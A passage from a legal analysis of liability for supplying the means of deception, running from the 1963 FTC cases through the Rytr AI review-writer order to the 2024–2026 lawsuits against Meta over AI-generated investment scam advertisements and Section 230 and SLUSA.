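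Later courts built the doctrine on that remark, though Brandeis hardly needed it to decide the case. Winsted chose the false words that shoppers read on the carton, so it would probably count as their maker even under *Janus*. The FTC brought the case under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which then banned only unfair methods of competition. Congress extended the ban to "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938, and courts applied the doctrine to those too.

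Two decisions from 1963 show how far this liability could reach. The first concerned Waltham, a famous Massachusetts watchmaker founded in 1849. By 1957 it had stopped making watches and clocks, and a new company in Chicago had taken over its name. The new company licensed the name to David Singer, who imported clocks from West Germany and recruited distributors through national advertisements. Some of these attributed the clocks to a "famous 150-year-old company".

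Under his licence, Singer had to pay Waltham 50 cents a clock and at least $50,000 a year. Waltham had the right to approve his advertising in advance, but his wife testified that they mailed drafts to the company and went ahead if they heard nothing. Waltham's officers knew about many complaints but did not cancel the licence until more than two months after the FTC had filed its own complaint. In *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), Judge Duffy upheld the FTC's order against the company, writing that it could not "sit back and ignore the complaints".

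The other case, *The Regina Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), concerned a manufacturer of floor polishers and vacuum cleaners. Regina gave retailers "suggested list prices", although it knew that shops usually charged less. The retailers printed the list price beside their own, which made an ordinary price look like a bargain. Regina had paid part of the cost of some of these advertisements, and the court held it equally responsible for them. The court held it liable for the others because it had supplied the misleading prices. Judge Kalodner wrote that the FTC did not have to prove an intention to deceive.

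### How the doctrine differs from Rule 10b-5

To prove deception under section 5, the FTC must show that a representation, omission or practice was material and was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. It does not have to find a consumer who believed the claim.

| | Private suit under Rule 10b-5 | FTC case for supplying the means of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bring it | An investor who bought or sold | Only the FTC |
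| What the defendant did | Made or spread a false statement, or otherwise deceived | Supplied something that others could use to deceive |
| State of mind | Intent or, in most courts, a high degree of recklessness | Disputed; for a product with honest uses, knowledge or reason to know |
| Reliance | Required | Not required |
| Loss | Required | Not required |

Consumers cannot sue under section 5. The buyer of the lithium shares could complain to the FTC, but the agency usually leaves the stock market to the SEC. Many states have similar statutes that let consumers sue, though courts in some states have refused to apply them to securities.

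Judges have been less clear about what the supplier must know. Kalodner wrote that intent was unnecessary and that the possibility of deception was enough. Yet the order he upheld applied only when Regina "knows or has reason to know" that its list prices exceeded the usual prices. Duffy stated the rule without mentioning knowledge, but he dwelt on the complaints that Waltham had ignored.

These decisions are easier to reconcile if one asks who supplied the deceptive content. Winsted and Regina supplied it themselves, so it mattered little whether they meant to deceive. A licence to use a trademark is harmless until someone misuses it, so the case against Waltham depended on what its officers knew. Even there, "reason to know" is easier to prove than scienter, because a company can have reason to know something it carelessly failed to notice.

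It is also unclear whether this is primary liability. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, collected inconsistent descriptions of the doctrine. The FTC called it a form of direct liability in 2024, but in 2008 it had told Congress that the doctrine was a way to "reach secondary actors". Several older courts called suppliers of gambling equipment aiders and abettors. Section 5, like section 10(b), does not mention aiding and abetting. If suppliers are only helpers, a defendant could therefore borrow the reasoning of *Central Bank* and argue that the FTC can pursue suppliers only for their own deception.

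### The three situations

The most recent official account of the doctrine is in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which cancelled a settlement with the AI company Rytr in December 2025. In it, the agency recognised "at least three situations" in which the doctrine may apply:

1. **The defendant supplies deceptive marketing material.** Regina's price lists are the FTC's example. The organiser of a pyramid scheme does the same thing by giving recruits false claims to repeat to the public.
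2. **The defendant supplies an inherently deceptive product.** The FTC cited a 1961 case about punch boards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries. A customer paid to punch a slip of paper out of the board and might win a prize.
3. **The defendant supplies someone it knows, or has reason to know, will use the product to violate section 5.** Waltham's licence to Singer is the example.

Punch boards are an odd example of the second situation, since customers may have understood the lottery. The objection was that shops had no lawful use for the boards. Mislabelled works of art, which suppliers sold to retailers for resale, are a better example of a product that deceives people by its nature.

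### Rytr's review writer

Rytr sold an AI "writing assistant" with 43 functions, including ones for writing emails, story plots and search advertisements, and earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023. In April 2021 it added a function called "Testimonial & Review". The user chose a language and a tone, such as "funny" or "critical", and typed a few keywords. Rytr returned up to three drafts, which the user could copy and post elsewhere.

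The FTC's *Complaint* quotes several drafts. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the draft described a dog that smelled better than ever, shed less hair and had a shinier coat. Another user asked about a roofing company and received a review that began "I am a roofer by trade" and claimed more than two years as a customer, though nothing the user had typed supported either claim.

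A $29 monthly subscription allowed unlimited output. According to the complaint, 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another produced more than 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches, an average of about 50 an hour for the whole month. A third signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews of a business with the same name.

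In September 2024 the FTC, then led by Lina Khan, voted three to two to charge Rytr with supplying the means of deception and with an unfair practice. The FTC based the unfairness charge on its view that Rytr's review-generating function had little or no legitimate use and was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. Rytr, which had already withdrawn the function, agreed to a settlement that banned it from selling any service dedicated to, or promoted as, generating reviews.

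Consumer groups supported the ban. Truth in Advertising (2024) stressed that users could get a review without entering anything about their own experience with the product. Consumer Reports (2024) told the FTC that fake reviews persisted because violators, including platforms that tolerated or helped them, faced few consequences. The settlement became final on 16 December 2024.

### The two dissents

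Ferguson, one of the two Republicans who voted against the complaint, thought it would make almost any tool for writing or publishing illegal. He listed pencils, paper, printers, word processors and billboards among the tools someone could use to deceive consumers. An honest customer could use Rytr's draft as a starting point and correct it before posting. He accepted that he might have supported the case if the function had no legitimate use, but he saw no evidence of that. The complaint did not identify any published review that Rytr had generated.

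For a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, Ferguson would require proof that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would violate section 5. He found the same principle in copyright law, where the Supreme Court refused in 1984 to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders that people could also use for piracy. He also raised free speech concerns and argued that the majority's theory would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review with it.

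Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, defended the details Rytr invented in its draft reviews. She argued that someone reviewing dog shampoo might not think to mention shedding until they saw it in a draft. If the dog was shedding more, the customer could correct the draft and publish a more useful review. She thought Rytr probably wouldn't have offered three versions to compare if it expected people to post them without checking.

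Holyoak also denied that the drafts were Rytr's own misrepresentations, since users chose the tone and decided whether to edit or post them. She quoted *Anixter v. Home-Stake Production Co.* (1996), a securities case that made a representation by the defendant the "critical element" of primary liability after *Central Bank*. If courts accepted that comparison, the doctrine would lose much of its advantage over Rule 10b-5. It would still cover Regina, which wrote its own misleading price lists, but it would be hard to explain why Waltham was liable for advertisements that Singer wrote.

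### The order setting the ban aside

By December 2025 the FTC had only two members, chairman Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. The White House had told the agency in its AI Action Plan to review past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The two commissioners set the Rytr order aside with Rytr's consent on 22 December, the date the FTC gives.

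They concluded that the complaint did not fit any of the three situations. It did not allege that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material. The review function was not inherently deceptive, because people could use it to draft honest reviews. And the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that customers were using the drafts to break the law. They also rejected the unfairness charge, for lack of evidence that the function had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury.

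Before it set aside the Rytr order, the FTC had reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify it, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. The same day it set the order aside, the agency sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews, so it was still concerned about fake reviews.

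No court has ruled on either version of the case. Holyoak complained in 2024 that settlements let the FTC advance legal theories that no judge would test. The legal theory in the 2025 order also went untested, since Rytr had no reason to oppose it. A later commission could return to the broader reading and could cite language from the 1963 decisions to support it.

### Pencils and invented details

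Like a pencil maker, Rytr leaves the customer to decide what to publish. But Rytr also supplies claims, such as that the writer is a roofer, and a pencil maker does not. In that respect it is like a stationer who sells cards printed with the words "My dog's coat is shinier than ever", ready for someone to sign. Some buyers own a dog with a shinier coat and can sign honestly, but most people who order 10,000 cards cannot.

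Ferguson and Meador were therefore too quick to dismiss the first situation. They wrote that the complaint did not accuse Rytr of creating deceptive material, but its unfairness count alleges that Rytr "created false and deceptive written content for consumer reviews". Holyoak's objection is better. A sentence about a shinier coat is neither true nor false until a particular person claims it as their own experience, and before then it is hard to call it anyone's misrepresentation.

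Her argument does not work for claims about the product itself. When one user typed the name of a replica Gucci canvas bag, Rytr produced a draft review praising its "hard shell exterior". A canvas bag is unlikely to have a hard shell, whoever writes the review. If a shop had published that sentence, Rytr would have looked much like Regina, which also gave retailers a false claim to pass on. One difference is that Regina knew its list prices were misleading, while the complaint does not suggest that anyone at Rytr had read the draft.

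The second situation is harder to prove, because a tool can invent details and still have honest uses. The heavy users' records suggest fraud, since nobody can check and correct 50 drafts an hour. But the complaint does not show how many people used the review function, so there is no way to tell whether the subscribers who generated thousands of reviews were typical customers or a small minority. The FTC would have had a stronger case if Rytr had sold the review function separately and advertised it to businesses that wanted fake customers, much as a service "tailored" to infringement can create copyright liability after *Cox*.

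### What would have shown knowledge

The third situation was the FTC's best chance, and the investigators already had some of the evidence. A business is not its own customer, so the subscriber who generated thousands of reviews of a business that shared its name was probably faking them. Ferguson and Meador mentioned only the large numbers of reviews, and did not discuss this subscriber. But the complaint shows that the records existed without showing that anyone at Rytr had looked at them. The following would have filled the gaps:

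- **Published reviews.** The FTC had the text of at least some drafts and could have searched review sites for the same sentences. A match would have answered the dissenters' most effective objection.
- **Internal messages.** An email in which an employee discussed the handbag account, or asked why a garage-door company needed so many reviews, would have been evidence of actual knowledge.
- **Complaints.** If a review site or a competitor had told Rytr about a particular subscriber and Rytr had kept the account open, the facts would have been close to *Waltham*.
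- **Help with posting.** Advice to a customer on how to spread fake reviews across several accounts would have shown that Rytr knew what the drafts were for.

It is debatable whether the FTC needed a published review. Kalodner wrote that the public interest favours stopping deception before it starts, and Ferguson acknowledged that the agency need not show that a claim deceived a particular consumer. But the FTC had records of hundreds of thousands of drafts, and a judge might reasonably have asked why it could not point to one that had been published.

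How a supplier was paid can also be evidence of what it knew, though payment is not an element of the violation. Waltham earned 50 cents on every clock, which gave it reason to watch Singer's sales. Rytr charged its heaviest users a flat fee, so it earned no more from 83,000 reviews of a moving company than from one.

### Tools for impersonation

The FTC has also tried to write the doctrine into a rule. In October 2022 it proposed to ban impersonating government agencies and businesses, and to ban supplying the means to do so. Its main example, according to *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking*, was someone who makes and sells fake identification badges for Internal Revenue Service agents. The proposed ban on suppliers did not say whether they had to know about the fraud. Commenters warned that it could make companies liable for fraud they knew nothing about,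 and the FTC left the supplier ban out of the final rule in March 2024.

On the same day, the FTC proposed a narrower version in *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). It would have covered anyone who supplied goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that a customer would use them for unlawful impersonation, and it would have extended the rule to impersonation of individuals. A seller of fake badges would be liable under either version, but a seller of an ordinary voice-cloning tool would be liable under the narrower one only if it had some warning about the customer.

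In *FTC Seeks Comments on New Impersonation Regulation to Counter Deepfake AI*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff thought the proposal could reach generative AI platforms and payment processors that knowingly served scammers. The firm also noted that it was unclear how the FTC would decide what a company had "reason to know". A rule would give the FTC more power than the doctrine alone, because the agency can seek civil penalties for many rule violations.

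The FTC scheduled an informal hearing on the proposal in a December 2024 notice, and its 2026 regulatory agenda lists the impersonation rule among its current rulemakings. On 24 September 2026 the FTC asked the public whether it should update the rule to address platforms' role in promoting these scams. This was an advance notice, an early stage of rulemaking that imposes no duties.

The 2026 notice focuses on companies that improve a scammer's reach. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's criticism of platforms that "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", whether legitimate or not. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* reports a concern that tech companies keep the revenue while others bear the risk. In his Rytr dissent, Ferguson had listed online advertising space alongside pencils.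 But a platform that optimises a scam advertisement does more than rent out space, because its software helps to choose who sees it.

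## 2024 to 2026: the lawsuits over Meta's AI advertising tools

Rytr never contested the FTC's theories, so no judge ruled on them. Judges have come closer to addressing the problem in a group of lawsuits against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, over advertisements that lured people into investment scams. Several of the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools helped write the advertisements. None of the rulings applied Rule 10b-5, but these are the closest real cases so far to the penny-stock promotion.

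### Section 230 and material contribution

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to protect online services from lawsuits over what their users post. Under it, a court cannot treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider". If a Facebook user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta.

An information content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. One advertisement can therefore have two providers, and a service that helps to create it can lose its protection. In a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a website for people looking for somewhere to live, the Ninth Circuit held that a service loses its protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the content. The website lost its protection for questions that required users to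 state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, but kept it for whatever users wrote in an open comment box.

The judges also gave the example of an editor, who does not contribute to what makes a libellous message unlawful by correcting its spelling, but does contribute by deleting the word "not" from a message that says someone did not steal a painting, because that turns an innocent sentence into a libel. In version A of the lithium example, the AI tool tightens the wording of the promoter's lie about a supply contract, which is like correcting the spelling. In version B, it invents a guaranteed return, which is more like deleting the "not".

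Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property, among others, but none for civil securities claims, so it can protect a platform from a Rule 10b-5 suit as well as from one under state law. Because Section 230 is a defence, the platform must prove that it applies, and plaintiffs can survive an early motion to dismiss by alleging facts that put this in doubt. The Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that a platform that loses such a motion cannot appeal until the trial court case is over, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

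The first important ruling on Meta's advertising tools came in June 2024. Scammers had used the likeness of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, to advertise sham cryptocurrency investments on Facebook. Forrest alleged that Meta's tools mixed and matched advertisers' pictures, video and text, and used generative AI to adapt advertisements to their audiences. Judge P. Casey Pitts, of the federal trial court in Northern California, let the case proceed because the two sides disputed how much Meta determined the look of the finished advertisements.

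The ruling in *Forrest* was generous to plaintiffs, because a company can control how a false advertisement looks without contributing to the falsity that makes it unlawful. The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* had a stronger argument because they alleged that Meta's software had also written some of the text.

### The China Liberal scheme

Morris Kandinov LLP's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) describes losses by two plaintiffs. Joshua Bouck, a fire captain in Los Angeles County, fell for the scam through Instagram advertisements while he was fighting the wildfires of January 2025. He lost more than $865,000. Atul Shah runs a small dry-cleaning business in Georgia. He and his wife lost about $1.8 million, including all their retirement savings.

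One advertisement came from an account called "AI Investment". It showed Savita Subramanian, who leads US equity strategy at Bank of America, offering free training with potential returns of 30 to 40 percent a day. Another showed Kevin O'Leary, an investor from the television programme *Shark Tank*. The advertisements led to WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers urged people to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a small Nasdaq-listed company. The advisers predicted returns of up to 380 percent within 30 days and offered to reimburse losses of up to 80 percent.

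China Liberal had publicly reported 29 million shares. According to the investors, it had secretly issued another 240 million to the scammers. As the victims bought, the price rose from $5.32 on 21 January to $7.90 on 29 January, and the scammers' associates sold. The next day the extra shares became public and the price fell to 15 cents. The investors estimated their total losses at more than $300 million.

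They sued Meta in June 2025, on behalf of themselves and the other victims. Their main claim was that Meta had aided and abetted the fraud under California law, and they also sued for negligence, among other things. Part of their case was that the scammers had used three of the tools Meta offers to advertisers:

- **Flexible Format** selects which of the advertiser's pictures and other material to include, and chooses the layout and where the advertisement appears.
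- **Dynamic Creative** combines the advertiser's pictures, videos, text and buttons in different ways, to produce a version for each person who sees the advertisement.
- **Advantage+ Creative** uses generative AI to change images, write new versions of the text for different audiences and insert buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group.

The investors said the scammers had used these tools to produce at least 86 variants of the advertisements featuring Subramanian. That number does not show which tool produced them, because an advertiser who uploads four pictures, five headlines and five buttons can get 100 combinations without generative AI.

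To test what the generative tool would add, a Reuters journalist had asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement asking people if they were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced several with that wording. It also produced others with new claims, including one that invited readers to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system", although the journalist had not mentioned a system. The test shows that the tool could add a false claim that the user had not supplied, but not that it did so for the China Liberal scammers.

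### Two rulings on the same day

On 24 March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg ruled against Meta on Section 230 in *Bouck* and in its favor in a second case about Chinese penny stocks, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*.

In *Bouck*, Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. Seeborg thought the investors had plausibly alleged otherwise. *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the main part of his reasoning. He accepted that Advantage+ Creative would not have produced the claims in the Reuters test, or those in the scammers' advertisements, without a prompt that inspired them, but wrote that "that language is still the creation of Meta". He also thought a jury could infer that Meta knew about the fraud. The claims for aiding and abetting, negligence and unjust enrichment went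 ahead.

The plaintiffs in *Suddeth* were financial professionals whose identities scammers had stolen. The scammers used the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida adviser, along with invented quotations, to promote a healthcare company called Pheton Holdings. Someone posing as Suddeth told a WhatsApp group that the shares would reach $45 to $50 that week. The shares lost about 90 percent of their value within minutes on 29 July 2025.

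Suddeth and the other plaintiffs said the scammers had made the advertisements and uploaded them to Meta. They blamed Meta for the software that decided who saw the advertisements, and argued that Meta had helped to develop the false message by making it more visible. Seeborg rejected this argument in his *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026). He called it "nothing more than an averment of facilitation", because Meta's tools were content neutral, working the same way for honest advertisers, and the scammers had chosen to misuse them.

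The distinction between generating and amplifying fits the wording of Section 230, under which immunity depends on who created or developed the content. But the two rulings do not show that Meta treated the two groups of scammers differently. Both groups bought their advertisements through the same system, and the *Suddeth* plaintiffs said they could not see the full extent of what Meta had done. They lost partly because they had not alleged that Meta's AI wrote anything. The law firm Finnegan suggested that *Bouck* could guide them in amending their complaint.

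Tools that rearrange an advertiser's material are harder to classify. Suppose a fund manager uploads a picture of one fund and a headline about another fund's 40 percent return, intending them for separate advertisements. If Dynamic Creative combines them, the advertisement is false, even though the manager supplied both parts and each is true. The software wrote none of the text, but it made the advertisement misleading by pairing that picture with that headline. A tool that only swaps one picture of Subramanian for another does not make an advertisement misleading in this way.

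Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, think *Bouck* could also support direct claims against platforms under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising. In their view, a plaintiff could hold a platform directly liable as the "creator" of false advertising by showing only that it provided the AI tool that generated the advertising, without proving knowledge. That goes further than Seeborg, who decided that Meta might have created part of the content for the purposes of Section 230 and did not consider whether that made Meta the advertiser. Defrauded investors could not use the act, because the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it protects commercial interests rather than deceived consumers.

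### How SLUSA ended the class action

Meta next argued that SLUSA, the 1998 law against state-law securities class actions, barred all of *Bouck*. China Liberal's shares were covered securities because they had traded on a national exchange. On SLUSA, the two sides seem to have disputed only whether the false statements were "in connection with" the purchase of those shares.

In *Chadbourne & Parke v. Troice* (2014), the Supreme Court had interpreted that phrase to require that the false statement make a significant difference to someone's decision to buy or sell a covered security. Bouck and the other investors pointed out that the advertisements never mentioned China Liberal. The advertisements only brought people into the WhatsApp groups, where the scammers later recommended the shares.

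Seeborg disagreed in his *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026), issued on 11 June. The investors said they would not have joined the groups or bought the shares without apparent endorsements from famous financiers. Seeborg compared the case to one from 2011, in which investors accused Citigroup of misdescribing the credentials of a client who was running a Ponzi scheme. He reasoned that in both cases the defendant had allegedly made a fraudster look respectable, and people had traded as a result. He also relied on a Ninth Circuit decision that a misstatement can have the necessary connection without being about a particular security.

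The investors cited a case against the brokerage Edward Jones, in which the Ninth Circuit had distinguished choosing a type of account from choosing a security. Seeborg replied that the customers in that case had complained about fees, and that the alleged deception had not led them to buy or sell anything. Bouck and the others lost money only because they had bought shares.

Seeborg concluded that the investors were trying to "have it both ways". He reasoned that SLUSA applied if the false statements had mattered to their purchases, and that otherwise Meta had not caused their losses. This is too simple as a general rule. A false promise of a free lunch might bring someone to a hotel, where a salesman persuades him to buy worthless shares. The promise would have helped to cause his loss without being a reason to buy. Subramanian's supposed endorsement was different, because it gave people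 a reason to trust the advice they later received in her name, so Seeborg was probably right about this case.

In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, law professor Eric Goldman calls such outcomes the "Ninth Circuit switcheroo", because plaintiffs get past Section 230 with an argument that then defeats the rest of their case. Meta had similarly argued that if its AI had helped create the advertisements, the case was about Meta's own false statements, and therefore about securities fraud.

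But the investors would probably not have escaped SLUSA by dropping their allegations about AI, because the statute also covers suits against helpers. Without those allegations, they would have faced the same Section 230 defence as the plaintiffs in *Suddeth*.

Seeborg referred several times to Meta's "misrepresentations" and "fraudulent statements", but he was taking the investors' theory as true in order to decide whether SLUSA barred it. He did not decide who made the advertisements. The Ninth Circuit describes the relevant part of SLUSA as requiring that "the defendants made a misrepresentation", but neither side seems to have disputed that part of the test.

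### What the investors can still do

The decisions leave a gap for a large group of people who bought listed shares. SLUSA bars them from bringing a class action under state law for aiding and abetting, and if they bring one under Rule 10b-5, *Central Bank* requires them to prove that Meta itself committed the fraud.

Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* without prejudice, so the investors may file a new case under federal securities law or in another form that SLUSA allows. Goldman doubted that they would try federal law, and thought it would be difficult or impossible to hold Meta liable under it. They would also have to move quickly, because investors generally have two years from discovering a securities fraud to sue, and the share price collapsed on 30 January 2025.

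Individual suits under state law are more realistic for these investors than for the lithium buyer, who lost only $8,000. The investors' lawyers were in touch with more than 500 victims, who had lost a total of over $64 million, or roughly $128,000 each on average. Shah and his wife could justify the cost of a lawsuit on their own. Groups of up to 50 could also sue together.

Meta's terms of service require users to bring disputes in the federal court for Northern California or a state court in San Mateo County. Ten groups of 50 victims would therefore probably end up in the same one or two courts. If a judge there combined their cases for any purpose, SLUSA could treat them as one large class action and bar them all.

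Seeborg also rejected the contract claims, which would avoid the question of who deceived whom. He read Meta's terms as rules for advertisers and a statement of Meta's aims, with no promise to do anything specific about scams. Meta has made the same argument in a separate appeal over fake advertisements. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) quotes Meta as calling it an "impossible task" to keep users from ever seeing misleading content.

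### The later cases

Two more groups of investors had sued Meta over similar schemes, involving shares in Ostin Technology in *Daigneau* and Jayud Global Logistics in *Irving*. The *Irving* plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint* describes how Jayud's price more than doubled within weeks, to nearly $8 on 1 April 2025. The scammers and their associates had bought 50 million shares at a deep discount and sold more than 45 million of them that evening and the next day.

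Judge William Orrick dismissed both cases on 17 July 2026. He agreed with Seeborg that SLUSA barred the investors' claims because they alleged that Meta had helped to create, optimise and target the advertisements. The investors had argued that Meta's role ended before anyone bought a share, according to *Meta beats two class actions blaming its scam ads* (2026), a summary by the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026) reports that investors in both cases filed notices of appeal. The Ninth Circuit could now decide how close an advertisement must be to a purchase for SLUSA to apply.

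Investor Maurie Daigneau is also a plaintiff in a *Shareholder Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed in New York against Ostin and nine individuals. The complaint does not name Meta as a defendant.

The advisers in *Suddeth* amended their complaint, but did not follow the example of *Bouck*. According to *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026), they dropped their claims about the advertisements and conceded that the impersonation had happened only inside WhatsApp groups. In May, Meta asked Seeborg to dismiss the amended complaint for good. It called the concession "fatal", understandably, since messages that scammers write to their victims in an encrypted chat are a very clear example of other people's content.

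In September 2026 three more people sued Meta, this time over cryptocurrency scams. They had clicked on Facebook or Instagram advertisements and joined WhatsApp groups, where scammers told them to send money or cryptocurrency to digital wallets. The balances they saw afterwards were "illusory", according to the complaint quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026), and the scammers would not let them withdraw anything.

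SLUSA probably does not bar this case. Ordinary cryptocurrencies are not covered securities, even if a court would class some of them as securities, because they do not trade on a national securities exchange or come from a registered investment fund. It is also unclear whether the victims bought anything. In June, Seeborg suggested that a purchase that never took place might be enough for SLUSA, but the supposed purchase would still have to be of a covered security, such as a share in a listed bitcoin fund.

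*Troice* also helps the crypto plaintiffs. The victims had bought certificates of deposit from a bank running a Ponzi scheme. The certificates were not covered securities, although the bank claimed to invest the money in securities that were. The Supreme Court allowed class actions under state law against law firms and others accused of helping the bank.

The crypto suit could therefore become the first to test whether a platform is liable as a helper because its AI tools contributed to a fraudulent advertisement. The plaintiffs would first have to overcome Section 230. They accuse Meta of taking part in the "creation, placement, and targeting of scam ads", but after the March rulings only the allegation about creation is likely to help them. A judge recently dismissed, with leave to amend, a suit against Google over scam cryptocurrency apps in its app store. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over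 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that the judge found Section 230 barred those claims.

### Could Meta be the maker?

Seth Oranburg, a law professor at the University of New Hampshire, thinks investors may be able to sue platforms even though they cannot sue those who merely help with a fraud. In *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026), he starts from the *Janus* test of ultimate authority and the Supreme Court's remark in that case about merely hosting a document. Oranburg infers that a platform that goes beyond hosting and uses generative AI to assemble an investment advertisement may have ultimate authority over that advertisement. It would then be primarily liable under Rule 10b-5 if investors could prove the other elements.

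No court has decided whether he is right. The rulings in *Forrest*, *Bouck*, *Suddeth*, *Daigneau* and *Irving* all came at the pleading stage, when judges take the plaintiffs' allegations as true and decide whether the case can continue. No judge has found that Meta's tools wrote any of the scam advertisements, and none has considered who counts as their maker under Rule 10b-5.

Section 230 and securities law apply different tests, although Oranburg writes that securities law "asks the same question." A company can lose its protection under Section 230 if it was responsible "in part" for creating something unlawful, whereas *Janus* requires ultimate authority over the statement. Ruth, the accountant who invented the lithium company's bank balance, helped to create the false figure but did not make the statement. An AI tool's owner could be in the same position.

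The advertiser starts the process of publishing an ad. According to the original *Suddeth* complaint, as quoted by Top Class Actions (2025), the advertiser chooses an objective, uploads text and images, picks an audience and sets a budget. Without those decisions there would be no ad. Meta does have a veto, since its terms let it "reject, approve or remove any ad for any reason, in our sole discretion". But a veto gives Meta less power over an ad than deciding what it says would. A newspaper can also refuse an ad, and readers do not usually think that the newspaper is making the claims in it.

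Meta has more control over how it communicates each advertisement. The advertiser approves a campaign, and Meta's software then chooses which version to show to whom. A court could treat Meta and the advertiser as joint makers, as the Second Circuit did with Pfizer and its partners. But the adviser in Janus had a great deal of practical influence over the prospectuses, and the Supreme Court gave more weight to who had the legal authority to issue them.

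The advertisement with Subramanian's picture came from an account called "AI Investment". Readers would have attributed it to that account or to her, not to Meta, just as viewers don't attribute a commercial to the television channel. A label disclosing that Meta's AI had generated the picture would change little, because it would not suggest that Meta was vouching for the returns. Attribution is not conclusive, since the scammers would still be makers if they used someone else's name, but it is evidence against Oranburg's argument.

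**Whether the advertiser saw the version shown.** Oranburg's argument is stronger on this point. If a scammer reads and accepts wording that Advantage+ Creative suggests, Meta is like the speechwriter in *Janus*, and the scammer makes the statement. The Reuters journalist could read the tool's output and decide not to use it. But if the software writes a new sentence after the scammer has approved the campaign, and shows it to one user without showing it to the scammer, Meta's system has chosen the words, the reader and the moment of publication.

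Even then, the scammer may have agreed in advance to whatever the tool produced and could have switched it off. If a company is a maker of the statements of an AI agent it leaves running on its website, as in version C of the lithium example, an advertiser who leaves Meta's tool running seems to be a maker of the tool's statements too. The better conclusion is that Meta and the advertiser would both be makers, since Meta would have exercised most of the control and the advertiser would have authorised it. The public record does not show whether the China Liberal scammers saw all 86 variants, so we cannot say whether this happened in *Bouck*.

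### Meta as a disseminator

Investors may do better to argue that Meta spread the statements. Under *Lorenzo*, someone who knowingly spreads another person's false statement, intending to defraud, can be primarily liable under limbs (a) and (c) without being its maker. Meta showed the advertisements to the people who lost money, so its conduct was visible to them, unlike the sham contracts in *Stoneridge*.

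Section 230 would normally block this argument, because holding a platform liable for spreading a scammer's words treats it as their publisher. But if the generative tools in Advantage+ Creative wrote part of what made an advertisement false, Meta would lose its protection for that part. The investors could then rely on the fact that Meta distributed it, without having to prove that Meta had ultimate authority over it.

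This would work only for falsehoods the tool contributed. In June, Seeborg treated the fake endorsements as the false statements that mattered to the investors' purchases. If the scammers uploaded Subramanian's picture and wrote the endorsement themselves, and the tool added only a line about a "proven system", Meta could argue that Section 230 protected it from liability for the endorsement. The investors would then have to show that the extra line had influenced them. They would need Meta's records to show which words came from the scammers and which from its software.

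The SLUSA ruling would help the investors with one element of a federal claim. Rule 10b-5 also requires a deception "in connection with" a purchase or sale, and Seeborg has already decided that the advertisements had that connection, on the facts the investors alleged. Reliance would be harder to prove. In March he had called the advertisements "facially ridiculous", and Tushnet, in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), asked how investors could then show that they reasonably relied on them. Meta could also argue that the price collapsed because the market learned about 240 million hidden shares, which were unrelated to the advertisements. The investors would answer that the scammers bought the advertisements to sell those shares.

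They would also have to prove that Meta intended to deceive them or was at least reckless. Meta denies knowing about the advertisements in *Irving* (Law360, *Irving et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2026), and a program that writes a false sentence has no intent.

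## 2023 to 2026: intent and knowledge when software writes the words

Scienter, the intent or recklessness that Rule 10b-5 requires, is hard to establish when software writes the false statement. *Lorenzo* offers little guidance, because Francis Lorenzo no longer disputed his intent when the Supreme Court heard his case. In version C of the lithium example, an AI agent told the buyer that the company had no debt, and nobody at the company knew about the answer.

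### How a company comes to have a state of mind

A company can know or intend things only through its people, and courts disagree about whose knowledge and intent count as the company's. Suppose the lithium company's finance chief knows about its $3 million debt, but the manager who takes investors' calls does not. The manager tells a caller, in good faith, that the company owes nothing. Neither employee has committed fraud. The company has scienter only if a court combines what the finance chief knew with what the manager said, an approach lawyers call collective scienter.

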